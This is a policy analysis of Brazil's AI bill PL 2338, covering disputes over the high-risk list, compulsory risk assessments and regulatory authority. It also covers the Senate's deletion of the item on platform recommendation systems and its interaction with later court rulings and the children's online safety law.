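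These existing rights mostly help individuals after a refusal and are less useful for finding patterns across applicants. If a lender approves 60% of applicants from one neighbourhood and 40% of those with similar incomes from another, no applicant can see the gap from their own score. An impact assessment could reveal it before the lender used the system. This is a good reason to restore the item, perhaps with a rule that lets lenders reuse documentation already prepared for financial regulators.

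Credit might already be covered as an "essential" private service, but the bill is unclear on this. The ministry has proposed defining essential services by regulation, which could either include or exclude credit.

### Courts, police data and deepfakes

The item on the justice system exempts software for administrative tasks. CDR would remove the exemption because administrative decisions can also obstruct access to justice. For example, a program that ranks cases by urgency could delay a hearing about someone's medical treatment for months.

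CDR's change would not require paperwork for all the harmless scheduling and filing software that courts use, since the item would still require a risk to individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law. This answers the objection that such paperwork would waste public money. The change might achieve too little, however, because the item covers only systems that help judges investigate facts and apply the law. A program that ranks cases could remain outside it even without the exemption, so the Chamber would have to name such programs to cover them.

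CDR proposes adding safeguards to the high-risk list's item on police analysis of large datasets. Police would have to anonymise the data where possible and respect principles such as necessity and non-discrimination. Without lengthening the list, this could fill a gap, because Brazil's general data protection law largely exempts public security and criminal investigations. However, "where possible" would leave police considerable discretion over whether to anonymise, since investigations often aim to identify someone.

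CGI.br suggests adding deepfakes used for disinformation and other harmful purposes to the high-risk list, separately from its proposed ban on non-consensual sexual images. It has not proposed wording for the item, which would be difficult to write because the other items describe what an organisation uses a system for, whereas almost any user of an image or voice generator can make a deepfake. An item covering every such generator would also impose high-risk duties on film studios and advertising agencies.

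### Should the preliminary assessment be compulsory?

The assessment was compulsory in earlier Senate drafts. Gomes said he had made it a good practice out of respect for economic freedom. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed going further by expressly describing it as voluntary, and an amendment recorded by the Senado Federal would have deleted the provisions altogether. A researcher quoted by Brasil de Fato complained that much of the bill had moved from binding rules to "good practices".

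CDR, CGI.br and the Management Ministry all want to make the assessment compulsory again, with some differences:

- CDR would let sector authorities simplify or waive it, for example for small companies and startups.
- CGI.br would allow simplification, particularly for smaller companies and low-impact systems, but its wording removes the option of a waiver.
- The ministry would require an official simplified method within two years of the law's publication and before the obligation takes effect.

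CGI.br makes the strongest case for a mandatory assessment. It argues that a risk-based law leaves companies much of the work of identifying and managing risks, so letting them skip the step that determines their duties is contradictory. The assessment could be a short comparison of the system with the legal lists, perhaps using a regulator's template. CDR adds that the duty would not hold back research, because the bill exempts systems that have not yet been released.

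The cost argument still has some merit. A compulsory assessment would apply to spam filters and stock-control software as well as to medical tools, and most of the completed forms would contain nothing useful to regulators. CGI.br points to the European Union, where a provider that considers its system not high-risk, despite its being in a listed area, must document why and register the system. That duty is narrower than the Brazilian proposals. A similar rule in Brazil would require a written assessment only when a system fell within one of the twelve uses and its maker relied on a condition or exception. It would cover the bakery's CV filter but not the spam filter, although it would miss companies that failed to notice their system was on the list.

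The two years planned for implementing the law could be a problem for the ministry's version. Ribeiro called that period an eternity in AI, and a short checklist should take less time to write.

### Who decides what is high risk

Under the Senate's text, sector regulators handle the technical details of AI in their markets, while the ANPD, as coordinator of the SIA, is supposed to keep the rules consistent. Brasil de Fato reports that the SIA would have full power to make and enforce rules where no sector regulator exists. CDR considers this arrangement enough to preserve the sector agencies' leading role.

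Dora Kaufman, who researches the social effects of AI, disagreed at the September hearing. She read the bill as giving the ANPD decision-making power well beyond coordination. She argued that classifying risk requires knowledge of the field where a system will operate, and that no central agency can have that knowledge for the whole economy. She wanted sector agencies to make the final decisions in their own fields and ministries to regulate the remaining sectors. The SIA's members would elect a coordinator from among themselves every two years.

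Alexandre Freire, a board member of the telecom regulator Anatel, also asked the committee to drop the proposal for a single supervisory authority. He pointed out that data centres involve the regulators for telecoms, electricity and water, and that existing law already lets agencies issue joint rules. He would prefer a law of general principles, which would become outdated more slowly than a detailed one. Kaufman was more cautious and asked at what point a law of principles would stop having any effect.

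In *PL 2338* (2024), the ANPD argued to the Senate that it should have a leading role because data protection already covers the public and private sectors. The ANPD and Anatel both have an institutional interest in the outcome, so their arguments matter more than their positions.

The case for sector regulators is strongest for uses that belong to one field, such as diagnostic tools, which a health regulator is better placed than the ANPD to judge. But hiring software works much the same way in a bank, a hospital and a phone company. If three regulators classified it separately, a rejected applicant could have a right to human review in one industry but not in another. Kaufman's plan for ministries has a further problem, because ministries use AI themselves and are less independent of the government than regulatory agencies.

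A workable compromise would let sector agencies propose additions to the list and write technical rules for their fields, and let the coordinator make binding decisions on uses that cross sectors or when agencies disagree. Ribeiro said that the law must make clear "who is in charge" and that a weak coordinator could be ineffective, but he also suggested rotating the agencies through a deliberative council. That council could settle disputes only if its decisions were binding.

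The regulators' authority to update the high-risk list may partly depend on another bill. Jornal Empresas & Negócios reported in May 2026 that the government had sent Congress a companion proposal to create the SIA. This is apparently Bill 6237/2025, which CGI.br discusses in a separate note on AI governance. Under the Constitution, generally only the president can propose laws that create or reorganise federal bodies, which probably explains the second bill. If Congress passed the high-risk list without a secure legal basis for the SIA, companies could challenge the authority of the regulators who are supposed to update the list.

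CGI.br has asked the Chamber to allow enough time between the publication of Ribeiro's substitute and the final vote for people outside the negotiations to examine the changes.

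## Platform recommendation and content moderation

The Senate's high-risk list had a thirteenth item, the AI systems that choose what people see on services such as YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, until senators deleted it a few days before the CTIA voted in December 2024. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) wants the Chamber to put it back.

### What the item covered

Gomes's draft of 28 November 2024 listed the "curation, dissemination, recommendation and distribution" of content by providers of internet applications. A system was high risk only if it met three conditions:

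- it worked on a large scale and was significantly automated;
- its objective was to maximise people's time on the service and their engagement;
- it could pose relevant risks to freedom of expression, access to information or other fundamental rights.

A video app that picks the next clip by predicting what will keep someone watching would meet the first two conditions, but a feed that shows friends' posts in chronological order probably would not. Regulators could check what the ranking software is trained to predict if a company says its feed aims for "relevance" rather than engagement.

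The item named recommendation but not moderation, which means deciding whether a post breaks the rules and should be removed, hidden or labelled. "Curation" might cover software that pushes borderline posts down a feed, but a filter that deletes hate speech is not designed to maximise engagement. Most moderation software would therefore have stayed off the list even if the senators had kept the item.

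Coalizão Direitos na Rede blurs this distinction. In its August 2025 paper, it asks the Chamber to restore the item in its old wording, but justifies the request by citing automated moderation and the limits of these tools in certain languages. A filter that handles slang or an Indigenous language poorly may delete harmless posts and miss real threats. That is a good reason to test filters, but the old wording would not clearly require testing unless the Chamber added moderation by name.

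### How the senators removed it

The pressure began before the November draft. In an opinion piece for Brasil de Fato, researchers Jonas Valente and Helena Martins wrote that platforms and allies of Bolsonaro had targeted the duties on content that automated systems recommend. In its news coverage, Brasil de Fato named Google and Meta among the companies resisting the bill. Congresso em Foco reported that resistance to liability for content had helped to stall it.

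The item survived that round. On 3 December, the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil backed the November draft in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), while warning about pressure from powerful industries.

The item had been removed by the committee's meeting on 5 December. The transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), records that Gomes had accepted, in whole or in part, amendments from senators Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader. Gomes called the item "excessively generic" and said that its technical imprecision could harm important sectors and freedom of expression. He rejected two amendments that would have kept or reworded it.

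He also rejected amendment 189, a narrower version that covered large-scale distribution and amplification of content on services that minors can use or that affect their rights. He argued that article 13 already protected minors. This is a poor answer because the protection he cited, the ban on systems for producing child sexual abuse material, doesn't cover a feed that shows a teenager hundreds of videos on extreme dieting.

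Rogério also secured a new article 77, which leaves rules on the circulation of online content to separate legislation if they could affect free expression. The article would cover recommendation as well as moderation, since both determine what circulates.

In return for these concessions, the government side got a text it could support and a quick vote. Brasil de Fato reported that an agreement between government and opposition allowed the committee to approve the bill without a roll call. The text kept "information integrity" among the law's founding principles, as well as the copyright rules, which mattered greatly to the government's senators. Rogério wanted those rules in a different law but did not press the point in committee. Nobody at the meeting set out a clause-by-clause exchange, so it is hard to say which concession was traded for which.

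Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, said that the amendments that produced article 77 and the deletions would come up again on the Senate floor. The text that reached the Chamber still lacked the item on platforms.

Digital-rights groups did not oppose the bill over this loss. Gomes named CDR among the organisations supporting his report. In *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, an analysis for Data Privacy Brasil, Zanatta and Rielli (2024) welcomed the committee's consensus and urged both houses to pass the text. These groups probably cared more about getting a law passed than about this one item.

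### Information integrity

The bill defines information integrity as the result of an information ecosystem that provides reliable, diverse and accurate information in time to promote free expression. In November, Gomes tried to make the idea acceptable to the opposition. He reworded the definition to stop anyone using it to justify censorship, and added freedom of expression to the criteria regulators may use to expand the high-risk list.

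A week later he deleted that whole criterion from article 15. It had covered risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism. He also deleted the draft's article 31, which required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before a commercial release. That article covered the environment and fundamental rights in general as well as information integrity, so deleting it affected much more than speech.

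References to information integrity remained only in article 2, as a founding principle, and in article 42, on reporting serious incidents, where Gomes rejected a separate amendment from Rogério's side of the debate. AI agents must therefore still report grave violations of information integrity, but regulators can no longer use such risks as a criterion for classifying a system.

André Fernandes of CDR told Agência Brasil that the cuts weakened the bill but might have little effect, because the bill still contained the principle. That seems too optimistic. If a popular chatbot repeatedly gave voters the wrong election date, the principle may help a judge interpret the law, but regulators who wanted to list election chatbots as high risk would have to rely on another criterion, such as a high potential for harm.

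### The arguments for deletion

Rogério mainly objected to the power that a vague standard would give the state. "Who will have the power to say what is reliable and what isn't?" he asked the committee, according to Senado Federal. He warned of a "ministry of truth" and said that only elected representatives could legitimately regulate the subject.

Earlier in the same meeting, Senator Humberto Costa, of the Workers' Party, had said that the bill was not about fake news or the people who spread it. He argued that someone who asks an AI system for an article should get accurate information, so the duty belonged to whoever produces the system. This is a reasonable defence of article 31, which concerned generative AI, but it does not justify the platform item, because a recommendation system spreads content made by others.

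Rogério's objection also applies more to the information-integrity criterion than to the platform item. Regulators would have decided whether a feed was high risk by looking at its scale, its objective and its risks to rights, without having to judge whether any particular video was true. The item named freedom of expression as one of the rights to protect.

Still, the fear that the bill would be used to regulate platforms had some basis. Just before the vote, the committee's chair, Carlos Viana, said the bill would help Brazilian society end the irresponsible misuse of information online. A regulator with the same aim could have pressed companies to show less of the content it disliked, and companies facing fines might have gone further than it asked.

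Gomes's complaint about imprecision also has some merit. In Brazilian law, "internet applications" include online shops, music services and news sites as well as social networks. A bookshop's recommendations could have led to a dispute over whether they maximised engagement and threatened anyone's rights. But this is a reason to narrow the item, for example to services with several million users, and Gomes rejected the amendments that would have altered it.

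A better argument for using a separate law is that the European Union regulates the recommendation systems of very large platforms mainly through its Digital Services Act, and the final version of its AI Act leaves them off the high-risk list. But Brazil has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act. The main proposal for one, Bill 2630/2020, passed the Senate in 2020 but stalled in the Chamber in 2023. Congress had therefore already failed to pass such a law when the senators left the matter to separate legislation.

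### What high-risk status would have required of a video feed

CDR responds to the free-speech argument by saying that governing an AI system should not be confused with regulating platforms. The November draft makes it possible to test this claim on a particular case. Suppose a 15-year-old watches one video about losing weight, and the app's ranking software then recommends a stream of increasingly extreme ones.

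Before releasing the software, the company would have had to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment and send it to the authorities. The assessment would have covered risks such as this one and the steps the company was taking to address them. The company would also have had to publish the conclusions, except for trade secrets, and update the assessment when the system changed significantly. Its tests for discrimination might have checked whether the feed showed videos by Black creators to fewer people than similar videos by white creators.

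CDR is right to the extent that none of these duties would have required the company to delete a video or made it liable for what a user posted. But if the assessment found that the feed was harming teenagers, the obvious remedy would be to show them fewer dieting videos. Those videos are mostly legal, and their makers would lose part of their audience. High-risk status would therefore have regulated the platform's design and had some effect on whose speech people see.

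The Chamber could reduce the danger by stating that regulators may require companies to test and change a ranking system but may not order them to promote or demote particular lawful posts or opinions. This would address Rogério's concern more directly than deleting the item did.

The rights to an explanation, a challenge and a human review would have been harder to apply. If ten million people each see 200 clips a day, a video app makes two billion recommendations daily, too many for people to review individually. The draft partly allowed for this by tying the rights to what was technically possible and waiving human oversight where it would take disproportionate effort. A general explanation and a button to reset the feed might have been enough for viewers, but a creator whose audience suddenly collapsed would have had a stronger claim to an individual review.

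Cost is a more serious objection here than for most items on the list. Large platforms adjust their ranking software all the time, and requiring a new assessment for every adjustment would be unreasonable. The cost would have depended largely on how regulators defined a "significant" change.

CDR, by contrast, argues that these systems can shape people's behaviour and discriminate, and that children and older people particularly need protection. For instance, an older viewer who clicks on one miracle cure may get dozens more. CDR refers to studies on these risks but does not name them in its discussion of the item, so its paper gives deputies little help in judging how common or severe the harm is. An impact assessment would produce some of that evidence, which only the companies can collect at present. The ban on harmful manipulation is unlikely to be a substitute for an assessment, because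 feeds are usually designed to hold attention rather than to cause harm.

### The request to restore the item

In the Chamber, the item faces a political obstacle because Canziani, the Special Committee's chair, has said that the committee would not debate platform regulation. CDR distinguishes between an AI system and a platform partly to get around this position. Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, has warned that leaving the subject to a separate law could cause delay.

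Coalizão Direitos na Rede asks in its paper for the item to return to article 14 but does not propose any change to article 77. If the Chamber restored only the item, the law would impose duties on recommendation systems while article 77 still reserved rules of that kind for a different law. A platform would have good grounds to challenge the duties in court. To avoid this conflict, the Chamber would have to delete article 77 or write an exception into it.

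Article 77 probably also prevents the regulator from adding video feeds to the high-risk list. The criteria for adding new uses still include harm to the development or the physical, psychological or moral integrity of children and adolescents, which fits the concern about these feeds quite well. But if the regulator used this criterion to list them, it would face the objection that only Congress can make such rules.

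Even if the Chamber restored the item, the Senate would make the final decision. The October 2026 elections filled two-thirds of the Senate's seats, so the senators who decide may not be the ones who made the deal.

### Platform rules adopted since the deal

Since December 2024 Brazil has gained two sets of platform rules, and they weaken the case for restoring the item exactly as it was.

The first came from the Supreme Court, which ruled in June 2025 that article 19 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, was partly unconstitutional. Senator Rodrigo Cunha had told the CTIA that court decisions would fill the gaps if Parliament did not act, and Rogério had objected to the case. Under article 19, platforms were generally liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them. Platforms can now be liable for many kinds of unlawful content if they ignore a private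 notice. The Court also presumes that they are liable for unlawful adverts and promoted posts. For the gravest content, such as child sexual abuse material, they must act without waiting for a notice and are liable for systemic failures. For crimes against a person's honour, such as defamation, liability still requires a court order.

The second is Law 15.211, the children's online safety law of September 2025, which took effect in March 2026. The ANPD enforces the law, which applies to digital services that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use. Companies must manage the risks their services pose to children's health and safety, and must offer parental controls that cover personalised recommendations.

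| | Deleted high-risk item | Supreme Court ruling | Children's online safety law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Feeds that maximise engagement | Unlawful content | Risks to minors |
| Must the company assess a feed's effects on adults? | Yes | No | No |
| Must it reduce a feed's risks to minors? | Yes | Only where unlawful content is involved | Yes |
| Can adults demand an explanation of recommendations? | Yes | No | No |

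The 15-year-old in the earlier example now has much of the protection that the deleted item would have given, but the older viewer does not unless the miracle-cure videos are unlawful. Neither set of rules would make a company check whether its feed treats creators of different races equally.

The ruling also makes CDR's point about moderation more pressing. A platform that risks liability for leaving a post up has a reason to remove more posts, and it will use automated filters to do this at scale. If those filters work badly in some languages or dialects, the people who speak them will lose more lawful posts. The deleted item would not have addressed this problem, and the Senate's text does not either.

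CDR's paper came out two months after the ruling and a month before the children's law, and it mentions neither. A request that took both into account would differ from the 2024 item. It could leave the protection of minors to the children's law, limit the high-risk category to very large services, and cover moderation filters as well as feeds.
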